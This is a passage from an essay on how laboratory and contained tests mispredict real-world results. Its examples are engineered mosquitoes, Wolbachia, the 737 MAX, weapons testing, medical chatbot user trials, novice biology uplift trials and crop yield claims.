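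Carvalho and colleagues report much lower figures for later trials, with 0.059 for a second Cayman trial in 2010 and 0.031 for their own trial in a suburb of Juazeiro, in north-eastern Brazil. In 2017, after these releases, Patil, Dasgupta and colleagues tested OX513A in outdoor cages in India that closely followed the Mexican design (*Elimination of a closed population of the yellow fever mosquito, Aedes aegypti*, 2022). In these cages, 41% of the females mated only with engineered males, 48% only with males of the target strain, and the rest with both. Releases at ten to one eliminated all five target populations within 10 to 15 weeks.

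| Test of OX513A | Competitiveness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory cages, Cayman strain | 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.7 |
| Outdoor cages, India | 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| First open trial, Cayman | 0.56 | 0.03 to 1.97 |
| Second open trial, Cayman | 0.059 | 0.011 to 0.210 |
| Open trial, Brazil | 0.031 | 0.025 to 0.036 |

The intervals for the two caged tests are rough calculations from the number of females. The laboratory result differed from the later open trials by a factor of about 20 for Cayman and 40 for Brazil. For this strain, outdoor cages predicted the open trials no better than the laboratory did. When engineered males outnumber wild males ten to one, a competitiveness of 0.9 gives them 90% of the matings, while 0.031 gives them 24%.

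Part of the gap comes from how researchers measure competitiveness in the open. Females that have already mated with wild males fly in from neighbouring streets and lay eggs, which lowers the estimate however well the released males compete. Carvalho and colleagues found evidence of this in Brazil, where the average estimate fell from 0.030 before suppression to 0.008 near the end. The males are unlikely to have become four times worse, but a steady inflow of mated females would account for a growing share of the eggs as the local population shrank. Cages have no such inflow, so the caged and open estimates do not measure quite the same thing.

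Larger releases compensated for the low competitiveness. In the second Cayman trial, the programme released 3,500 males per hectare per week. After 23 weeks and 3.3 million males, there were 80% fewer mosquitoes than in nearby untreated areas, as Donnelly reports in *80% suppression of a field mosquito population using engineered male mosquitoes*. The campaign group GeneWatch objected, in SciDev.Net's *GM trials slash dengue mosquito numbers*, that the programme had needed far more males than it expected and that the method was therefore inefficient. The figures support this objection. The laboratory result implies that less than one released male per wild male would obtain half of the matings, whereas the Brazilian estimate implies 32.

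The Brazilian team avoided this mistake by using a small open release to set the size of the main one. For six weeks they released 2,800 males per hectare per week. From trapped adults they estimated that there were 3.7 engineered males for each wild one, and 10.2% of the larvae glowed, which gave a mating competitiveness of 0.031. They calculated that engineered males would get half of the matings if about 25,000 were released per hectare per week and the wild population stayed the same. Later, releases averaged 28,600 over a six-week period. The same calculation predicts 54% for that period, and they observed 43%. The prediction was about 1.3 times the observed figure, a far smaller error than that from any cage.

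The factory could not produce enough males for the original 11 hectares, so the team cut the area to 5.5. There, the estimated number of wild adults fell by 95%, from 418 to 20 per hectare. Egg traps showed a smaller reduction, about 80% relative to an untreated area. Whether some OX513A genes survived in Brazil's wild mosquitoes is a separate question about side effects. Oxitec employees co-wrote the Brazilian and Indian studies, but the company's chief scientist also co-wrote the unfavourable Mexican one.

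### The same males in two tests

Comparisons between the laboratory and the open usually involve different teams, years and mosquitoes. Aldersley, Pongsiri and colleagues (2019), in *Too "sexy" for the field?*, removed most of these differences by testing one engineered strain in both a laboratory and a semi-field enclosure at the same site in Thailand. The strain had fluorescent sperm and was a research model that nobody planned to release.

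In the laboratory, two engineered males competed with two wild-type (unmodified) males for one female in a container of less than three litres. An engineered male copulated first in 68.8% of 160 trials. In the semi-field test, the researchers released 100 males of each type and 100 females into a netted enclosure of 6 by 9 metres for most of a day. Engineered males had inseminated 49.2% of the recaptured females that had mated. The engineered males' competitiveness fell from 2.2 in the laboratory to 1.0 in the enclosure.

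The two tests also measured different events. In the laboratory, the researchers recorded the first copulation, a proxy for fatherhood, and removed the pair while they were still coupled. In the enclosure, they examined the females for sperm. A male that is quick to grab a female may be worse at inseminating her, so the change in measure could explain some of the drop. Using the same measure in both places would have made the experiment more informative.

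### Why males do better in cages

Insects without an inserted gene can also have low competitiveness in the open. Carvalho and colleagues cite estimates of 0.1 for screwworm flies and less than 0.01 for Mediterranean fruit flies in successful programmes that sterilised males with radiation. Radiation damages insects, so these figures do not isolate the effect of captivity.

Inbreeding is one possible cause. When a colony starts from few insects, relatives mate and harmful recessive genes take effect in their offspring. Before the Mexican trial, researchers had crossed OX3604C for five generations with a colony founded from ten local populations, which should have replaced almost 97% of the genome not linked to the inserted gene. The strain still did badly, so inbreeding in the original colony is unlikely to be the main explanation, although the trial did not measure inbreeding. Aldersley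 and colleagues cite evidence that crossing laboratory lines partly restores normal reproductive traits. This is consistent with inbreeding, but crossing would also dilute adaptations to captivity.

The evidence for adaptation to captivity is somewhat better. A colony goes through many generations in small, crowded cages at constant temperature, and males that mate quickly there leave the most offspring. The OX3604C males in Mexico came from a line kept this way for more than 20 generations, whereas their rivals had been breeding in the outdoor cages for about four months. Aldersley and colleagues cite an experiment in which mating performance evolved within five generations.

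Adaptation could also explain why the Indian cages gave such a favourable result. The target strain there had lived in a laboratory since 2011, six years before the trial, so both groups of males were laboratory insects. Patil and colleagues defend the strain by citing its performance in earlier laboratory tests and its similarity to field mosquitoes at a mitochondrial gene. Neither shows how it would compete outdoors with males recently caught in the wild. An outdoor cage stocked with a laboratory strain exposes engineered males to outdoor weather without testing them against wild competitors.

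Small spaces can make a male seem more competitive than he would be in the open, even if his colony has not adapted to them, because he does not have to search for females. Two of the Mexican experiments used small and large cages at the same time, with equal numbers of each type of male. By the study's counting rule, engineered males fathered 33 of 63 egg batches in the small cages and 86 of 220 in the large ones. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance, especially as results varied widely between cages. In India, 11% of females mated with both types of male, and Patil and colleagues suspect that confinement led to repeated encounters.

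There is less evidence that rearing and handling are causes. Aldersley and colleagues raised engineered larvae on high or low rations, in tap water or with added water from household containers, and found no significant effect on mating in either test. In Mexico, the engineered males were slightly larger than their rivals and survived well, although staff had sorted them by hand. These results don't rule out damage when males are mass-produced, perhaps half a million a week, and released from a moving vehicle. The Brazilian estimate combines the effects of the gene, factory rearing, transport and migration, which the trial could not separate.

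The inserted gene may do harm that appears only outdoors, like the interactions in wheat and salmon. Facchinelli and colleagues could not rule this out for OX3604C. They proposed testing other strains with the same gene, which would show whether the gene or that particular strain caused the problem.

Models based on small-cage measurements can also mispredict results in larger indoor cages. In *Large-cage assessment of a transgenic sex-ratio distortion strain*, Facchinelli, North and colleagues (2019) studied malaria mosquitoes whose engineered males produce 95% male offspring. They put measurements of survival and development into a population model and compared its predictions with three trials in large indoor cages. In two of the three, the model overestimated the effect and underestimated how much the results would vary.

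### Wolbachia as a contrast

Some programmes release mosquitoes that carry *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that females pass to their offspring and that makes *Aedes aegypti* less able to transmit dengue. These programmes release females as well as males so that the bacterium will spread. It spreads because eggs fail to hatch when a male with *Wolbachia* mates with a female without it.

Whether the bacterium spreads depends on how common it is and how much it reduces a female's offspring. Let p be the share of mosquitoes that carry it, and s the share of offspring a female loses by carrying it. Suppose every female carrier passes it on and incompatible matings always fail. A female without the bacterium then loses her offspring whenever her mate has it, so her relative success is 1 − p, compared with 1 − s for a carrier. The bacterium therefore spreads only while p is greater than s. A contained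 test that underestimates s will make the strain look easier to establish than it is.

The strain wMelPop blocked dengue virus strongly and did well in cages. After releases in Australia and Vietnam it became common, but it declined once the releases stopped. It shortens the mosquito's life and makes stored eggs less likely to survive, effects that probably matter more through a dry season than in a cage. Laboratory studies had already found both effects, so the cage results were misleading mainly about whether the strain could persist outdoors despite them.

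The wMel strain, which harms mosquitoes less, also spread in cages and then established itself in wild populations in northern Australia. A later randomised trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, released wMel mosquitoes in 12 of 24 areas covering part of the city. The results, published in 2021, showed 77% fewer confirmed dengue cases among people living in the treated areas. Both strains did well in cages, and only the open releases clearly showed that one would fail in the wild and the other would succeed.

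### When the tested AI model is not the deployed one

Mosquito programmes release descendants of the insects they tested, and the colony may have changed in the meantime. In the laboratory trial of OX3604C, every engineered insect carried two copies of the gene. When the Mexican team checked their crossed colony before the outdoor trial, they found that between 4.7% and 8.7% of the gene copies were the unmodified version, so these insects differed genetically from those in the laboratory trial. Their model indicated that these unmodified copies made little difference to the result.

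A deployed AI model is normally a copy of the one the developer tested, and its weights do not change in storage, so inbreeding and adaptation to captivity have no direct counterpart once training has ended. An engineer can verify that the copies match with a checksum, a short code computed from a file that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. However, training on test material can make a model look better than it is.

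Developers can, however, change a system after testing it. They may evaluate an intermediate version of a model and then continue training, or store the weights at lower numerical precision to make the model cheaper to run. After release they may rewrite its standing instructions, connect a new tool or adjust the filter that blocks certain requests. Users then get a system that differs from the tested one, even if it has the same name. Unlike drift in a colony, these changes result from the developer's decisions, so the developer can record them and repeat the tests each time.

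The choice of tests to repeat still matters. The Brazilian factory checked every week that the mosquitoes glowed and that the lethal gene worked, and inspected at least 1,500 pupae from each release batch for stray females. These checks would have shown if the colony had lost the gene, but not if the males had become worse at winning mates. Similarly, a checksum can confirm that an AI system's weights are unchanged, but it can't detect changes to the instructions, tools or filters around them.

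## Operators and users missing from the test

A product can perform differently in the field than in its developer's tests, even if the product itself is unchanged, because different people are using it. A bench test of a pump measures only the pump, but breakdowns in service also depend on whether a fitter installed it correctly and whether an operator noticed the warning light.

A simple model shows how large the error can be for a device that gives advice. Let a be the chance that the user gives the device the information it needs, and b the chance that the device then gives the right answer. Let c be the chance that the user acts correctly on a right answer, and d the chance that the user succeeds anyway when the device has not given one. If the device never reaches the right answer from poor information,

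chance of success = a·b·c + (1 − a·b)·d

When testers evaluate the device alone, they give it complete information and score its answer directly, so they measure only b. Suppose b is 0.95, a is 0.7, c is 0.5 and d is zero. The device scores 95% in the test, but its users succeed 33% of the time. Raising b to 1 would increase the users' success rate only to 35%.

The same test can underestimate real-world performance if users are good at catching mistakes. If b is 0.5, a and c are both 1, and users recover from 60% of the device's errors, they succeed 80% of the time.

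### Pilots and the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, in redesigned housings. The engines and housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Two 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, after false sensor readings activated MCAS. All 346 people on board died.

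The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both accident investigations and reviewed how Boeing had assessed the function. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) bases its account of the flights on the preliminary accident reports.

As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. A high reading from either angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate it. MCAS then moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. A separate pair of cutout switches disconnected the stabiliser's motor from these commands.

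Boeing rated unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the system's safety requirements would be, and it depended on how pilots would respond. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and correct it immediately with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches.

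Pilots tested this hazard in an engineering simulator. Boeing made the simulated stabiliser move as fast and for as long as MCAS would move it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column become heavier. Boeing did not simulate a cause, such as a faulty sensor, because it was studying how pilots responded to the movement, whatever the cause. In a real sensor failure, the false reading would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator tests included none of these warnings. After Boeing decided in 2016 to revise MCAS for flight at lower speeds, pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator and the rating stayed the same.

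Three crews later faced the full set of symptoms. On the Lion Air flight before the first crash, the left sensor read about 20° higher than the right, and the captain's stick shaker ran for the whole flight. The crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain turned off the motor with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again. The pilots worked through three checklists and trimmed the aircraft manually for the rest of the flight.

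The next crew to fly the aircraft faced the same sensor fault. After they retracted the flaps for the second time, the stabiliser automatically pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots fully countered each movement except the last few.

On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the left sensor read 59° higher than the right. The pilots discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them soon after the second automatic movement. But the aircraft was already out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the data suggest the switches were back in their normal position, and another automatic movement pushed the nose down.

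None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed safely. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several simultaneous alerts. Pilots had taken part in the simulator tests, so including people in a test is not enough unless they face the confusion that a real failure would cause.

The report does not show that a more complete simulation would have changed the rating or prevented the crashes. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt stressed that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would have recovered. The design itself also allowed one faulty sensor to push the nose down repeatedly. The weakness in testing had been known since at least 2002, when a joint FAA and industry study found that no methods were available to evaluate the probability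 of human error in operating a particular design.

### Engineers' tests and soldiers' tests of US weapons

Aircraft accidents are rare and very different from one another, so they cannot show how often tests without ordinary operators mislead. The US Department of Defense has a larger record, because it puts weapon systems through developmental tests and then operational tests with typical users. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) gives several counts of how many systems met their reliability requirements at that stage:

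| Period | Systems in operational testing | Share meeting reliability requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1990 | Largest programmes | 41% |
| 1996–2000 | Largest programmes | 20% |
| 1997–2006 | Largest Army programmes | About 33% |
| 2006–2011 | 52 systems reported to Congress | 50% |

Systems did better in other counts. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, had reported that only 30% of 170 systems since 1985 had not demonstrated their reliability requirements. DOT&E's *State of Reliability* (2010) says that operational tests found about 75% of systems "suitable" over 25 years. Suitability also covers matters such as maintenance and training, and a system could miss its reliability requirement and still be judged suitable. In the count of 52 systems, half missed their reliability threshold but testers judged only 30% unsuitable. The counts cover different systems and periods, so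 they do not form a single trend.

These figures show how many systems fell short in operational tests, but they don't include each system's earlier result, so they don't directly measure how well earlier tests predicted later ones. The most direct evidence of a gap comes from Paul Ellner, who said at the National Research Council's workshop that a substantial percentage of systems were substantially less reliable in operational tests than in developmental ones. The council adds that this gap may explain why many systems failed after testers had judged them to be making good progress.

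The fall from 41% to 20% may have happened because the weapons became less reliable, rather than because developmental tests became worse predictors. In the mid-1990s the department eliminated sets of military standards and severely cut the staff who oversaw engineering and testing.

The council gives several reasons for the gap between the two kinds of test. Developmental tests usually follow a script, so the operators know in advance what will happen. They seldom involve typical operators or maintenance staff, and they often do not fully represent an enemy's actions. They may also omit some stresses of real use, so that design faults appear only in the operational test. The available counts cannot be used to separate the effect of the operators from that of the other differences.

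Testers may also count failures differently, because the department does not require the same definition in both tests. Suppose a radio stops working 10 times in 1,000 hours in each test, and careless maintenance causes 4 of the stoppages. Counting every stoppage gives an average of 100 hours between failures, while excluding those caused by maintenance gives 167. The ratio error is 1.67, even though the radio and its users behaved the same way in both tests.

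Operational testing is an imperfect guide to service because it usually lasts only a few months, which is too short to reveal many faults. But it comes before full-rate production, when the government can still demand changes or stop the program. The department cancelled none of the 52 systems in the 2006–2011 count. Late repairs can be expensive. After seven years of producing the F-22A fighter, the Air Force had to budget an unplanned $400 million to fix quality problems and help the aircraft meet its basic reliability requirements.

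### Members of the public using medical chat models

People who use an AI model for advice have to describe their problem, interpret the reply and decide what to do. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much is lost in these steps through a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, run between August and October 2024.

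Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about patients with common conditions and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chat models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who used whatever method they normally would at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Participants handled up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group.

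The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, compared with an average of 94.9% for the models alone. The control group had significantly higher odds of naming one, by a factor of 1.76, although that ratio implies it still succeeded less than half of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. About 43% of all responses were right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. Testing the models alone would therefore have suggested that access to a model helps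 people identify conditions, when participants with access did worse.

The model of advice at the start of this section roughly shows where the right answers were lost. The chat models mentioned a relevant condition in an average of 69% of conversations, so a·b is about 0.69. Since b is about 0.95, a is about 0.72. Participants' final success rate was below 34.5%, so c is at most about 0.5, even if every correct final answer came from the conversation. Users therefore lost roughly a quarter of the right answers through their descriptions, and at least half of the rest between the conversation and the final response.

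The models' responses contained an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant, so participants were not simply ignoring good advice. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left important information out of their first message, and only 7 of those added symptoms later. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar terms. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

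Of the three models, Command R+ was the least accurate at naming conditions when tested alone, but it mentioned relevant conditions most often in conversation. The margins of error for the conversations overlap, so this reversal could be due to chance.

Medical training does not remove the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system's help than without it, and in both cases they did worse than the system alone. In another, doctors with a chat model were only marginally better at diagnosis than unassisted doctors, and the model alone did better than either group.

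### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Developers could save a lot of money if a cheaper test predicted how well people would do when using a model. Bean and colleagues checked whether either of two tests did. One was MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's accuracy on them with the success of the people who had used that model.

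Across 30 combinations of model and scenario, the models' accuracy on the exam benchmark was higher than the participants' accuracy at naming conditions in all 30 and at choosing a course of action in 26. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the benchmark while participants scored below 20%. The benchmark scores were also largely uncorrelated with the participants' results, so a developer could not have predicted those results by subtracting a fixed amount from the benchmark scores.

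The other candidate was a simulated patient, an AI model told to act as the patient and consult another model. The researchers ran ten conversations for each combination. The simulated patients did better than real participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right action 57.3% of the time. They were also too uniform, choosing the right action either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations.

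Bean and colleagues fitted a straight line for each model across its ten scenarios to measure how well the simulation predicted the human results. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people also scored 10 points higher. A slope of 0 would mean no relation. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. For conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, in the same order.

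These slopes are imprecise because each rests on only ten scenarios. The margin for Command R+ on conditions is plus or minus 0.51, so a moderate relation is still possible. The comparison also shows only whether the tests identify the scenarios that people find difficult. A hospital choosing between products needs to know which model will help its patients most, and three models are too few to establish whether benchmarks rank models correctly.

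*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) offers an explanation for the poor predictions. In benchmark cases, someone has already selected the relevant facts and put them in usable terms. Patients begin with a vague or mistaken account of what is wrong, and a benchmark score doesn't measure how the model handles that stage. In the notation above, the benchmark sets a to 1 before the test begins.

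### Novices in a biology laboratory

Leaving users out can also distort tests of whether AI models make dangerous work easier. Models have outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, raising concern that they could help untrained people learn laboratory skills with both peaceful and harmful uses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help novices do physical laboratory work.

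The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI models. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks.

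Four of the 77 participants with models completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not significant. Participants with models had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, though the clearest difference, in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish.

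Because so few people completed the sequence, the researchers later combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access might therefore reduce success somewhat or more than double it, although the estimated probability that it helped was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

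The benchmarks did not yield a numerical prediction of how many novices would succeed. The nearest thing is a companion survey, in which specialists and people with strong forecasting records expected 27% of the participants with models and 12% of the others to complete the sequence. Both forecasts were too high, by a factor of 5.2 for the group with models and 1.8 for the group without.

The trial is less clear evidence against their forecast of the relative benefit. They expected models to multiply completion by 2.25, which is within the 95% interval for the observed ratio (0.24 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing the sequence. Although the result is good evidence that few novices completed the work under these conditions, it is weak evidence that models made no difference.

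Tests on a screen showed a much larger benefit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). However, the models alone often did better than the novices using them. Including users in a test therefore reveals one loss in performance, and moving from on-screen tasks to lab work may reveal another. The two studies' effect sizes are not directly comparable, because one study scored answers and the other scored physical results.

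Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer, whereas experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical terms. Some of what the participants needed may also have been hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues add that randomised trials in other fields, including software development, have often produced results that benchmarks did not predict.

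Testing the models without users made them look more capable in both the medical and the laboratory studies. A health service relying on the medical benchmark would have expected a benefit that patients did not receive, whereas a regulator using the biology benchmarks would have erred on the side of caution, as laboratory tests of *Bt* proteins are meant to do.

### Newer models and more practised users

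Developers can reasonably object that both trials are out of date. The medical study used models from 2024. When the study was published in February 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson, citing internal data, told reporters that the company's current models were significantly better at answering health questions and that it had phased out the tested model, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. The laboratory trial began with models available in June 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as an estimate of the worst case.

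Independent evidence on health advice is less encouraging, at least for models available by early 2026. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, ten times each. The most accurate, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. Newer models showed no overall improvement, although models that reason before answering had become better at recognising cases that needed only self-care. This study also tested the models alone, so it cannot show whether people got better advice.

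More medical knowledge would have helped little in the study by Bean and colleagues, because the models alone already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. If every correct final answer came from the models and users' behaviour did not change, raising that figure to 100% would increase participants' success by less than two percentage points. Newer models could help much more by asking about missing symptoms, which would raise a, or by giving a clear recommendation, which would raise c. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* proposes testing such behaviour directly, including whether a model asks key questions first and corrects unsafe plans. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

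No one appears to have published a repeat of either randomised trial with 2026 models. In a newer Google study at one hospital, a chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients while physicians watched every conversation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study, which had no comparison group. The study gives some reassurance about supervised history-taking but does not show how patients would do if they used a chatbot on their own to decide whether to seek care.

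Users may also improve with practice, and neither trial tested this well. Participants in the medical study dealt with at most two scenarios. Those in the laboratory trial had more opportunity to learn, with four hours of training and then eight weeks with the models. Participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, but the interval was wide enough to include a large benefit. Participants' belief that the models were helping declined between weeks two and eight. People who have used such tools for years might get more from the same models.

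### When people do better than the test predicts

The medical study was also a contained test, and its participants were not ill. Ethan Goh of Stanford University told CNA that people may ask about invented cases differently from how they ask about their own health. A real patient can describe a symptom that no scenario mentions and has a stronger reason to persist. But fear or pain could make the conversation worse, so it is unknown whether real patients would do better or worse than the participants did.

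The format of a test can also make a model look less reliable than it would be with users. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how urgently to seek care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* evaluated it soon afterward. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) cites that test and argues that the way evaluators pose a case contributes to the failures they record. Neither study had human participants, so the second supports doubts about structured tests but doesn't show how patients would have done.

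People can also recover from errors that a test of the device alone would count as failures. Some participants in the medical study steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes, and the first Lion Air crew landed an aircraft whose flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down. In NIST's pilot, the meal planner scored much better with human testers than on fixed prompts. Machines may also be under more stress in developmental tests than in service, especially when engineers increase the stress to make parts fail sooner.

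Who should take part in a test depends on its purpose. A health service needs to know how typical patients will do, including those who write one vague sentence and stop. An agency worried about misuse also needs to know what a skilled and persistent user could achieve, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their results with novices may understate this. For the health service, testing only with experts would overstate how well patients would do, because experts' questions already contain much of the knowledge that patients lack.

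## Yield trials, coding benchmarks and the selection of winners

A test with the right users can still overstate performance if it measures a proxy, or if someone picks the best of many noisy results. The two causes need different remedies, and a simple sum separates them:

observed gain = gain in the wanted outcome + proxy gap + error

The proxy gap is the gain in what the testers measured minus the gain in the outcome they wanted. The error comes from luck, such as planting on a fertile patch of soil.

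Suppose a gene raises grain yield per hectare by 2% on a farm, but raises the yield of widely spaced plants by 10%. A breeder plants one small, widely spaced plot, which happens to be on good soil, and records a gain of 20%. Planting many more plots at the same spacing would bring the average down to 10%, because differences in soil would cancel out. To measure the 2% gain, the breeder has to plant at the density that farmers use.

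Luck averages out across all the candidates in a trial, but not for the winner, which won partly because it was lucky.

### Published yield gains

In *Scale up trials to validate modified crops' benefits* (2023), Khaipho-Burch, Cooper and colleagues accuse leading journals of publishing misleading yield claims. Papers from the previous two decades reported that changing one or a few genes had raised yields by 10% to 68%. Plant breeders consider a gain of 1% to 5% in one generation a breakthrough, and they confirm it with trials over several years at many sites. The critics, who include breeders and geneticists from universities and public institutes, say that no study claiming a yield effect from one or a few genes has held up under farm-like conditions. They presumably mean the large claims, since they also describe a small gain that did.

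Several of the faults they list are proxy gaps. Some researchers measure the length or width of grains instead of the weight of dry grain per hectare. Others weigh the grain from single plants, or space the plants much further apart than farmers do. A gene that makes a plant taller lets it take light from its neighbours, but this advantage disappears when every plant in the field has the gene.

Small plots also have a larger share of their area near the edge, where plants face less competition. In a plot one metre square, 64% of the area lies within 20 centimetres of the edge, compared with 8% in a plot ten metres square.

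Trial results can also differ from farm results when the comparison variety is outdated. Khaipho-Burch and colleagues note that older varieties can yield 4 to 17 times less than current commercial ones. A gene may improve an old variety by correcting a weakness that breeders have already removed from the varieties farmers now buy.

Selection adds to these errors. According to the critics, some researchers record several plots and then report only the best plots or plants. More often, they do not replicate the trial at all. The critics attribute this partly to the cost and strict regulation of trials with modified plants, and partly to journal editors who send such papers to molecular biologists for review instead of plant breeders.

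They also have a theoretical reason to doubt large gains. Farmers and breeders have selected for yield so intensely that they should already have found any gene variant that helps in most environments. This argument is weaker for genes from other species, which breeders could not obtain by crossing. It also does not rule out genes that become useful when farming changes. For example, the dwarfing genes of the Green Revolution greatly raised yields because farmers used them with more synthetic fertiliser, and high winds were less likely to damage the shorter plants.

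### How much to shrink a winning result

Statisticians correct for lucky winners by shrinking each result towards the value they would have expected before the trial. Suppose the true effects of many candidate genes follow a bell curve centred on zero, and each measurement adds an independent error that also follows a bell curve. Then

expected true effect = observed effect × variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + error variance)

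If true effects have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and errors have one of 5 points, the variances are the squares of these, 1 and 25. The multiplier is then 1/(1 + 25), or about 0.04, so an observed gain of 20% implies a true gain of about 0.8%.

Averaging independent plots divides the error variance by the number of plots. With 100 plots, the error variance falls from 25 to 0.25, which raises the multiplier to 1/1.25, or 0.8. An observed gain of 2% would then imply a true gain of 1.6%. An observed gain of 20% would almost never occur, because nearly all the averages would lie within three or four percentage points of zero.

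The more candidates a researcher tries, the more luck is likely to inflate the best result. If 20 genes all have no effect and the researcher measures each one once, with the same error of 5 points, the largest apparent gain will be about 9% on average. With 1,671 such genes, it will be about 17%. Luck of this size could account for the smaller published gains, but not for one of 68%.

The multiplier of 0.8 is correct only if the errors in the 100 plots are independent, but plots in one field share the same weather. Suppose the season adds a common error with a standard deviation of 3 points to a gene's results. The error variance is then 9.25, and the multiplier falls to about 0.1. Tending the plots carefully doesn't remove the seasonal error, so breeders need to run trials over several years as well as at several sites.

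The formula also shrinks the estimate for a real breakthrough too much if a few genes have far larger effects than the bell curve predicts. Zeller's mildew-resistance gene, which doubled wheat yields in an infected glasshouse, may be one of them. Khaipho-Burch and colleagues limit their scepticism to yield without pathogens or environmental stress.

### From 1,671 genes to one

Between 2000 and 2018, the seed company Corteva field-tested about 1,671 genes to find ones that improve maize, using more than 3,331 DNA constructs. Simmons, Lafitte and colleagues (2021), who report the results in *Successes and insights of an industry biotech program*, count at least 22 of the genes as validated leads, a success rate of just over 1%.

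Khaipho-Burch and colleagues describe the same programme less favourably, reporting that 22 genes did well enough in an initial trial to justify more work but only one, *zmm28*, produced the kind of improvement the company wanted. Further testing was essential at this scale. A trial that wrongly passes one useless gene in 20 would pass about 84 out of 1,671 useless genes, so a few dozen early successes could all be luck.

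*zmm28* is a maize gene that normally becomes active in the leaves once the plant has six of them. Corteva's researchers attached a different genetic switch, which turns it on earlier and more strongly. Wu, Lawit and colleagues (2019), in *Overexpression of zmm28 increases maize grain yield in the field*, describe how they tested it:

1. They produced 52 versions of the maize, each with the gene inserted separately, and grew them in the field. Of these, 46 yielded more than the unmodified control.
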